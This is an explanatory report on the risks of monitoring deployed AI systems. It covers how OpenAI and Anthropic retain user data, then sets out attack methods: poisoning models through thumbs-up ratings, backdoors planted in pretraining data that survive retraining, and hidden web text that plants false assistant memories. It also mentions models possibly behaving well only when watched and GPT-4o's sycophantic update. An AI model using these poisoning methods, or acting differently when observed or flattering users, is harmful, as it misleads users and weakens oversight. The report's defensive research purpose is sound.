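# Security and ethical risks of monitoring AI systems in long-term use

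## What is collected when a deployed AI system is monitored

Post-deployment monitoring is any continuous or periodic measurement of an AI system after it has gone into real use. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do it to find faults, catch misuse and notice changes in a system's behaviour. Many businesses that build these models into their own products do it too. Monitoring data consists of users' prompts, the system's outputs, users' ratings, activity logs, account details and the safety flags that automated checks add.

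Much of the data collected through monitoring is personal, and some of it is stored for years. An attacker who can add to it may be able to change how a model behaves. Anyone who can read it learns what users asked about their health, work or families. The company that holds it can use it for new purposes or against the user.

Companies cannot avoid the problem by doing all their testing before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give several reasons. Pre-release tests run in controlled settings, and no set of test prompts covers what real users do. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so one good result does not guarantee the next. A deployed model also sits inside a larger system of servers, tools and filters that the usual benchmarks do not measure. And some models can detect that they are under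 evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. (This last point is awkward for monitoring as well, since a model might also behave well only while someone is watching.)

### What monitoring measures

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, comes from a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The team started with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops with 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium, and it expanded its reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop notes by theme. The report groups what practitioners do and worry about into six categories, but does not measure how well any monitoring method works.

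| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Noticing that a model has become stale |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Timing a task on given hardware and recording downtime |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to people? | Tracking how well people and the AI perform together over time |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Checking whether a model hides its abilities to subvert monitoring |
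| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Checking that use stays within the acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Looking for side effects of use on other people |

These categories need very different amounts of personal data. Operational monitoring can mostly run on timings and error counts. But a person or program usually has to process the text of a conversation to judge whether an answer was good or whether a user was planning a fraud. Workshop participants also wanted to know more about users than they do now, such as whether they are children or doctors, because the risks depend on who is using the system.

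Rao and colleagues list the risk that monitoring will infringe security and privacy among the barriers that affect all six categories. One participant asked how to review system logs for reliability while preserving privacy. The papers they cite note that language models in therapy apps handle very private material, and that an identifier that reveals nothing by itself can expose a user when combined with timestamps and activity details. This is evidence that people who run monitoring regard the exposure as a real problem, but it doesn't show how often harm results.

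### One conversation from capture to deletion

Suppose someone with a free ChatGPT account asks about the side effects of a medicine and uploads a photograph of the prescription. Under the 24 August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, the company collects the question and the photograph. It also collects the IP address, device identifiers, approximate location, time of the request, features used and any feedback on the answer. It gets the person's name and date of birth from their account. OpenAI also records which advertisements people on the Free and Go plans view, and advertisers may tell it what those people have bought.

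The stored data can include information about people who never agreed to its collection. A prescription, for example, probably shows a doctor's name. Collection is also where data poisoning can begin, which means planting data that a system will later learn from or rely on, in order to change its behaviour. Anyone with an account can submit such data through the prompt box or rating buttons.

Automated classification comes next. According to its *Transparency & content moderation* (version of 4 May 2026), OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A safety classifier automatically labels a conversation or account as showing a type of risk. No person has to read anything at this point, but the label is new data about the user, and it can be wrong. For example, a question about the maximum dose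 of a painkiller might come from a careful patient or from someone in danger, and flagging the careful patient would be a false positive. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance.

OpenAI then stores the conversation on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and around the world. Each additional copy can leak or be missed when the data is deleted. For example, deleting a chat does not delete a photograph saved separately to the user's file library.

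More parties may hold data when a business uses an AI system. If a pharmacy chain builds its own assistant on a developer's application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software sends requests to a model, the pharmacy and the developer may each keep a record. If the pharmacy connects outside tools, the companies that run those tools apply their own retention rules. Who holds the data also depends on the cloud service, even among services offered through Amazon. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that when a customer uses Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stay in Amazon's environment, but when the customer uses the separate Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles them. Where an employer provides the chatbot account, its administrators may be able to read what staff type into it, as OpenAI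 tells users of its business accounts.

The two developers' consumer rules differ most on human review. OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers access user content for four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support and fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out. It also sends selected portions to providers for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label examples. Anthropic bars its employees from accessing consumer conversations by default, except where the user has agreed to share data as part of feedback or where designated safety staff need access to enforce its Usage Policy. For its API, OpenAI gives access to authorised employees and "specialized third-party contractors", according to a page captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms.

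A reviewer can misread a fragment of a conversation, or copy it. By its own account, OpenAI logs all access to user content, which should deter snooping and help investigations, but a log alone does not stop a reviewer who has permission to look. OpenAI also reports that its business products have passed a SOC 2 audit, a standard outside check of security controls, but users cannot learn from a pass how often staff open conversations.

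If the review or the classifier detects a violation, the company can act on the account. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the model's answer, may prevent the chat from being shared, and bans accounts in limited cases. Anthropic reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but this is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken, because appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans and people with a good case may never have filed one. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to what anyone typed, such as registration from an unsupported country.

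Companies may also use conversations for training or product work. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of 13 March 2026). It does not train on business customers' data by default, though it invites organisations to share it. When someone presses Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation, which users may not expect. In Europe, OpenAI also uses past chats to personalise advertisements for Free and Go users who consent.

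Secondary use means using monitoring data for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for. For example, a developer might keep a log to detect abuse and later use it to train a model. During training, planted data can change the model, and private details can pass into a system that answers other people.

When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, it disappears from view immediately and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days. The company makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Courts can also override this schedule. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times and other plaintiffs demanded that the company keep consumer and API data indefinitely, and OpenAI appealed the resulting order.

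### How long the data stay

The retention period is how long a company keeps monitoring data before deleting it. The consumer defaults below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The business defaults come from OpenAI's API documentation, an OpenAI training page on its business plans, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

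| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs; some features keep a copy until the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days; longer for some services under the customer's control |
| Business chat accounts | Until deletion; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more | Until deletion, then up to 30 days |
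| Content that breaks usage rules | No fixed period | Up to 2 years after an automated flag; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Consumer chats in training data | No fixed period for de-identified copies | De-identified, up to 5 years, if the user allows training |

A 30-day retention period is common, but for consumers it starts only when the user deletes something, so chats that are never deleted have no end date. Temporary chats in ChatGPT are an exception and are kept for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years.

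If the company keeps flagged conversations and their scores for the maximum periods its rule allows, it deletes each conversation after two years and keeps the score for another five. During those five years, nobody can check the score against the conversation.

Some business customers can obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment by the provider not to keep prompts and outputs after processing a request, with stated exceptions. OpenAI requires approval for ZDR and still keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with ZDR.

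OpenAI's API documentation and Anthropic's two retention articles are undated, so the age of these rules is not always clear. The OpenAI documentation is recent, since it describes a service shutdown of 24 September 2026 as past. Anthropic has changed its figures; in an earlier version it gave 90 days for deleting prompts and outputs and ten years for feedback data.

### What changes over the years

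Stored data reveals more about a person as it accumulates. A single question about a medicine reveals little, but five years of questions may amount to a medical history. Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep old data, because they need it to detect drift, which is change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. At the pharmacy, a new drug could bring new questions, a model update could make the assistant's answers longer, and a regulator could revise a recommended dose so that last year's correct answer is now wrong. To detect such changes, the pharmacy has to compare current data with a baseline, meaning reference data, often from an earlier period. Rao and colleagues note that tracking performance over the long term may require extra logging and a longer period of observation. Good monitoring therefore tends to involve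 keeping more data for longer, which a cautious user would not want.

Each round of training on user data gives planted material another chance to affect the model and leaves some personal data where users can't delete it. Anthropic tells users that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but that their data will remain in models already trained and in training runs under way.

Providers may narrow or expand the purposes for which they use collected data. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. Anthropic appears from the outside to have moved the other way. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that the company did not train on customer data unless the customer opted in. Consumers now have a model-improvement setting that covers ordinary chats and coding sessions. Turning it on extends retention to five years for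 chats the user starts or resumes afterwards, including old ones.

The people in charge of the data also change over time. A company has to enforce its access rules anew with every reviewer it hires and every contractor it replaces, and the company itself may change owners. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (18 May 2026 version), OpenAI may disclose personal data to the other parties in a merger, reorganisation or bankruptcy while they examine the deal, and may transfer the data to a successor along with its other assets.

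## Poisoning a model through user feedback

Feedback poisoning is data poisoning that an attacker carries out through ordinary prompts and ratings, without breaking into any system. If a developer trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, anyone who rates an answer, including an attacker, can slightly influence what the model learns.

### How ratings become training data

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the models in ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people or by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an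 answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Researchers call this family of methods reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some versions skip the separate scoring step and train on people's judgements directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers labelled good or bad, which is what a thumbs button produces. OpenAI doesn't name the method it uses for ratings in its description, so experiments with DPO and KTO may differ from what a large developer does.

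People were corrupting systems that learn from users long before chatbots. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) used anti-abuse work at Google to describe how attackers pollute training data to shift a classifier's boundary between good and bad input. Rando and Tramèr (2023) then poisoned the human preference data used in RLHF, so that a trigger phrase made a model comply with harmful requests. Fu and colleagues (2024) built PoisonBench, a benchmark for attacks on preference learning. An ordinary user controls only the question, but as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues point out in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), attackers in this kind of work typically control the answer as well.

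### What one user can do

Hillel and colleagues list several reasons why developers considered user ratings low-risk. One person's ratings should have a negligible effect among everyone else's, preference training seemed to change tone and style but not factual knowledge, and users cannot write the answers they rate. The team built an attack to test these assumptions.

Since the model writes every answer, the attacker first has to get it to produce a false one. Hillel and colleagues use prompts that ask the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one. The attacker then gives the false answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. Models mostly follow these prompts. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%, while Zephyr-7B, the small open model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of replies.

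The main experiments train with KTO. Its loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is:

L(θ) = E[ 1 − σ( f · β · ( r(x, y) − z(x) ) ) ], where r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

- θ stands for the model's weights, and E for the average over all examples in the feedback data.
- x is a prompt, y is the answer, and f is the rating: +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training.
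- r(x, y) compares the two. It is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability and positive if the answer has become more likely.
- z(x) is the average of r over the answers the model now gives to x (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model). It measures how far the model has moved on that prompt overall.
- β is a positive constant that sets how strongly a change in r counts.
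- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

When an answer has a thumbs-up, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the answer more likely. A thumbs-down reverses the sign and makes the answer less likely. Because σ is steepest around zero and flattens on both sides, an example has the most influence early in training, before the model has moved far.

The model in training begins as a copy of the reference model, so r starts at zero for every prompt, not only for those to which Hillel and colleagues attribute the strength of their attack. A simplified case shows more clearly why two equally likely answers help the attacker. Suppose the model can give only two answers: the false one with probability p and the true one with probability 1 − p. A thumbs-up on the false answer raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so it has little effect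 if the model already gives that answer nearly every time. If the false answer is very rare, each thumbs-up has a large effect, but the attacker rarely gets to give one. The average increase per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99, so an even split gives the attacker about 25 times as much influence. Thumbs-down ratings on the true answer also raise the log-odds of the false one, which doubles the effect.

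The attack also has to carry over to normal questions that do not ask for a random choice. To test this, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public feedback dataset. They promoted a claim about a non-existent animal, false financial news, and code that turns off a security check on internet connections. For comparison, they also wrote poisoned examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do.

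| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in two-option questions | Given in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 5% before; 51% after, or 65% if the attack prompt also contained the target question | No effect at this volume |
| Invented fact, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |
| Invented fact, with direct access to the data | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news | 34% before; 81% after | No effect at this volume |
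| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% |

The attacks barely changed the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the direct-access attack, and it stayed around 60% in the user-only version.

The two-option results are less alarming than they look because random guessing would score 50%. The rise from 5% to 51% means the model stopped rejecting the invented fact, not that it came to prefer it. The 65% result does show a modest preference. On the news items, the model already picked the false headline a third of the time before the attack.

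The false claims usually failed on open-ended questions, which are most of what real users ask. The team ran 45 trials over ten mixtures of clean and poisoned data. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time, but a single user is very unlikely to supply half of a large company's feedback. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between things it already does than to make it assert something it has learned to deny. If so, this attack is more practical for reinforcing bad habits already in the training data, such as careless coding, than for planting invented facts.

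*LLM Hypnosis* appeared under a new subtitle at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. That version added the open-ended tests, the DPO runs and a check on Qwen, so it is broader than the original and less favourable to the attack. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below 51%. DPO also proved hard to poison in a later experiment, reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). There, a tenth of the preference pairs trained a model to express a negative view of AI when a certain kind of topic came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on Pythia and 7% on Qwen. The models' preference for the poisoned answers carried over only partly to what they wrote.

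Hillel and colleagues used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, far fewer than a leading commercial model. They tested no commercial system, and a company may filter ratings in ways outsiders cannot see. They reported the problem to major providers.

### Whether more data dilutes the poison

A large developer may collect millions of ratings, so one person is unlikely to succeed in poisoning the model if the attack requires a fixed share of them. A larger dataset gives no protection, however, if a few hundred ratings are enough regardless of the total.

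The false-news experiments suggest that the attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, although adding clean ones weakens it somewhat. In an earlier version of the paper, 1,000 poisoned examples gave 85% success among 2,000 clean ones and 73% among 10,000. The ICLR version also reports 73% with 10,000 clean examples but gives the ratio as 1:100, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples, a tenth as many. The more cautious reading is 1,000.

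In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues made the strongest case that poisoning a model takes a nearly fixed number of documents, whatever the model's size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the pretraining data, meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected an attack that made a model obey harmful requests after a trigger.

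The attackers in Souly and colleagues' study wrote the poisoned text themselves, which a user pressing a thumbs button cannot do. Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is also a very simple behaviour, and clean data rarely contain the phrase, so training on them does little to correct the behaviour. The study left open whether more complex behaviours would need more poisoned data.

Later results suggest that they do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of prompts, and the success rate on a single attempt was 51%. The number of documents did not predict the result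 well either. With a rare trigger and 50,000 documents, success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, though Hu and colleagues ran each of these tests only once.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the success of their attack depended on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset, not their number. They hid a preference for a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, in fine-tuning answers that never mentioned the subject. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss in a model's general quality grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They did not study attacks aimed at a particular behaviour, so their result does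 not rule out that some attacks need only a fixed number of poisoned examples.

So the 250-document result holds for one kind of attack and should not serve as a general threshold. Teaching a model a narrow response to a rare trigger seems to take a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples. For a broad attitude, the share of poisoned examples matters, probably because the training data also contains clean examples on the same subjects. Teaching a model false claims about well-known topics may be more like teaching it an attitude.

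Theoretical results are somewhat reassuring about preference data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how many samples an attacker needs to steer RLHF and DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that misleading RLHF on stored data may take a large set of poisoned preferences. None of these studies measured an attack on ratings at the scale of a large developer.

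### When honest ratings distort a model

Ratings can also damage a model when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

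The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new signal from thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The episode still shows that a developer can train on sincere feedback and get a model that serves users worse.

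OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs ratings as one measure, so the A/B test shared a weakness with the training signal it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the numbers look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

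Some raters who are not attackers still give dishonest feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites work showing that standard RLHF in effect combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each alternative ranked below it. Under this rule, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. For instance, a user who wants a chatbot to favour one politician could rate every balanced answer as if it were terrible. The developer would find it hard to tell this user from someone who sincerely disliked the answers.

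### How well the defences work

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defence against their attack, so support for each of the following measures comes from related experiments or from reasoning.

A developer can limit how many ratings from one account enter the training data. With a limit of five, the 200 poisoned examples in the main experiment would take 40 accounts instead of one. This would stop a lone user with a single account, but not a group or someone who can register accounts in bulk. The developer should lose little data if most people rate answers only occasionally, so the limit seems worth having even without an experiment to support it.

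Source tracking means recording which account supplied each rating, so that the developer can give suspicious sources less weight or remove them later. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a method that learns how far to trust each source and can reverse the ratings of one that consistently disagrees with the others. The paper also warns that where people legitimately hold different values, the method could override a minority's preferences instead of filtering out an attacker. That is a serious drawback for a chatbot with users in many countries.

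Tracking ratings by account also conflicts with privacy. Anthropic and OpenAI both de-identify some of the conversations they keep for training. If de-identification removes the link to the account, a developer who discovers an attacker a year later can't easily find that person's ratings. Keeping the link leaves everyone's conversations easier to trace. As a compromise, the developer could label each account's ratings with a random code and store the list matching codes to accounts separately, but anyone who obtains both can still identify the users.

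Poisoned feedback is hard to filter out by its content. A filter might catch the rather odd prompts in the published version of the *LLM Hypnosis* attack, but the team found little difference in effect between several wordings, so an attacker could probably reword a blocked prompt. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the training data, and none consistently removed their poison. They gave one filter a full description of the attack, and in another test a separate model rewrote every answer. Their attacker generated the answers, which gives much more control than rating them, so these results show the limits of filtering more than the likely outcome for user feedback. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal training data that adjusts how much it removes. It can still miss small sets of poisoned examples or discard a lot of clean data to catch them, and a few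 hundred bad ratings among millions would be a very small set.

Developers can also make the training method less sensitive to reversed preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of them, including deliberate ones. According to the paper, earlier methods for stored preference data mainly dealt with random errors. An attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, so they do not cancel out as random errors tend to.

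Held-out checks test the model on questions it was not trained on. General tests of ability are nearly useless for finding targeted poison. TinyMMLU scores barely moved in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of targeted attacks on fine-tuned models, poisoned models stayed within one percentage point of the originals on three standard tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied poisoning intended to extract a company's private training data, and the usual quality scores mostly stayed the same. A check on the right topic would do much better, but the developer doesn't know which topic the attacker chose. The developer could look for topics that have recently attracted many similar ratings and write test questions about those.

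Auditing the finished model may help as well. Draganov and colleagues used automated investigators to question poisoned models and also asked the models directly about their preferences. These audits sometimes revealed the attack, but they were less effective when the behaviour appeared only after a password. The team recommends combining audits with records of where the data came from.

Developers can also hold new ratings for several weeks before training on them. This gives them time to ban abusive accounts and discard their ratings, and drift alarms may detect a sudden change in feedback. The studies here did not test this measure. It does not stop an attacker who stays unnoticed, and it requires developers to keep conversations longer and delays the correction of real faults.

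Rollback worked in April 2025 because OpenAI still had the previous version and because staff and users noticed the fault in ordinary conversations within days. An attacker who promotes insecure code for one service leaves almost every conversation unchanged. By the time someone finds the problem, the developer may have released several updates built on the poisoned model, and going back to a clean version would undo the improvements made since. The developer would also have to remove the attacker's ratings from its stored data, or the next round of training could bring the problem back.

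### What survives retraining

Further training on clean data can weaken a planted behaviour, but developers cannot rely on it. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger and then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The effect declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They did not test whether their attacks would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a real product receives.

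Hu and colleagues did test this for their agents. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, with an ordinary file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO on safety preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, all on clean data. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were much lower but fairly stable, at 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Success generally rose with model size, which suggests that larger systems may be more vulnerable, although *PoisonForge* found no consistent relation to size in fine-tuned models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A test straight after pretraining would have understated the danger, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the behaviour later appeared.

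These attacks entered through pretraining documents, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings. Hillel and colleagues describe the changes they caused as persistent, but their main experiments measured the model after a single round of preference training. None of these studies tracked the effect of a poisoned rating through several later updates, which a model would go through at a company that retrains regularly.

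If the developer knows which ratings are bad, it can return to a version of the model from before they arrived and repeat the later training without them. This removes the ratings' direct influence, but the attack can still affect the assistant or its successor in two ways. Retraining does not remove false notes that an attacker planted in the assistant's memory, because they are stored outside the model. The poisoned model may also have already written training answers for its successor, since OpenAI fine-tunes partly on answers from existing models. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, a preference passed from one model to another company's model through answers that never mentioned the subject of the preference. They had instructed the first model to hold that preference, so it is still unclear whether a preference planted through ratings would spread the same way.

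For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run. A developer can isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, restrict which commands it may use, and require a person to approve risky ones. These limits can stop a harmful command even if the developer never finds the poison that caused it.

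## Poisoning an assistant's memory and document stores

An attacker can also corrupt an assistant without changing its model. Many assistants save notes about a user between conversations, and many businesses connect their assistants to a store of documents, such as product manuals or patient records. The assistant consults these notes and documents before it answers. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or harmful content in them, which the assistant trusts in a later session. Memory poisoning that targets a document store is called retrieval poisoning.

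### From planted text to a changed answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise an article on a health website. The page contains hidden text designed to make the assistant save a note that this person always buys from a certain online pharmacy. Three weeks later, the person asks where to fill a prescription. The assistant reads its note and recommends that pharmacy, even though the website's owner never had access to the person's account.

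The planted text can enter through anything the assistant reads, including web pages, emails, shared files and the results of connected tools. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the text can then get into storage. The assistant may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, or summarise a conversation that has ended or grown too long. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

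Users rarely tell an assistant to save a memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of the ChatGPT memory entries it examined were created without a user command, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found the same for 95% of 7,051 memory updates.

Storing information can also remove details that would have warned the assistant later. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that if the assistant rewrites a web page in its own words, the note looks like the assistant's own work. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a planted payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. If the assistant saves the account details but not the date, it may send a July payment to the wrong account.

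Next, the system has to retrieve the planted text. Some assistants put every saved note in front of the model, but large stores usually rank texts by similarity to the question:

s(q, t) = cos( f(q), g(t) )

- q is the user's question and t is a stored text.
- f and g are encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
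- cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

The system passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model. An attacker's text therefore has to resemble the expected question closely enough to be among those k, and then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) wrote each planted text in two parts, one to meet each condition.

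### How often planted memories work

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured storage, retrieval and use separately on six leading models. They paired documents with attackers' goals in 700 combinations, 500 meant to change the assistant's preferences or beliefs and 200 meant to change what it does with tools. An automated search found wording that worked across many documents. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the planted preferences and 91.5% of the planted actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the preferences and 6.5% of the actions.

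The team then mixed the planted notes with harmless ones and started new conversations, in which a separate model chose the notes the assistant would see. It chose the planted note in at least 90% of conversations on a related subject and at most 18% of those on an unrelated one. Across all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations for preferences and 3–66% for actions. On unrelated subjects it succeeded at most 1% and 5% of the time, respectively, so a planted note about pharmacies would rarely affect advice about holidays.

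The attacker in this study needed no access to the memory, which is realistic, but did need carefully tuned wording. A cruder attack, disguised as a user review, almost never worked on the GPT and Claude models, but it often worked on the other three models when they managed their own memory. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each stored the planted note in 24 of 25 cases. The team picked these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how often an attack would succeed.

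*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the effect lasts by planting text once, in a single tool result, and following an agent through runs of up to 60 sessions. It compared five memory systems. In runs where all the tasks came from one area, such as banking, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8–21% of later tasks. Tailoring the planted text to each memory system raised this to 9–46%. In longer runs that mixed several areas, the effect weakened over time in four systems. In the fifth, Letta, which keeps a core set of notes always visible to the agent, the attack's success rate was still around 15% after more than 30 sessions.

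The attack was much weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then carried out the attacker's goal in none of the later tasks with the memory system Letta, and in at most 5.3% of them with the other systems. The 5.3% rate was for Memora, but the successful attacks were spread so widely that 45% of its runs had at least one. These sessions were sequences of simulated tasks, and none of these studies followed a real person's assistant over months.

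Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a similar drop when they re-tested an earlier attack called MINJA. MINJA's creators had reported success rates above 70% on most datasets. The re-test used an agent that looks up hospital records and keeps one memory shared by all staff. A malicious user tried to make it return one patient's data when asked about another. With an empty memory, two attack messages succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. Success fell to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on the Llama model when the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient.

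The attacker's entries still made up about a quarter of that memory, a far larger share than they would in a busy hospital. But the rates rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the attacker sent four messages and the agent retrieved ten entries per question instead of three. The experiment used only one pair of patients and matched questions to memories by spelling rather than meaning, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

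Chen and colleagues report a higher rate. In 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, the planted content persisted in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. Their set-up assumes that the content reaches the agent during a task that uses memory, and the later task includes cues that may lead the agent to retrieve it. The harm rate therefore applies only to attacks that meet these conditions. Dash and colleagues also report an average of about 50%, but they count an attack as successful as soon as the content is in memory.

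### How much of a document store an attacker needs

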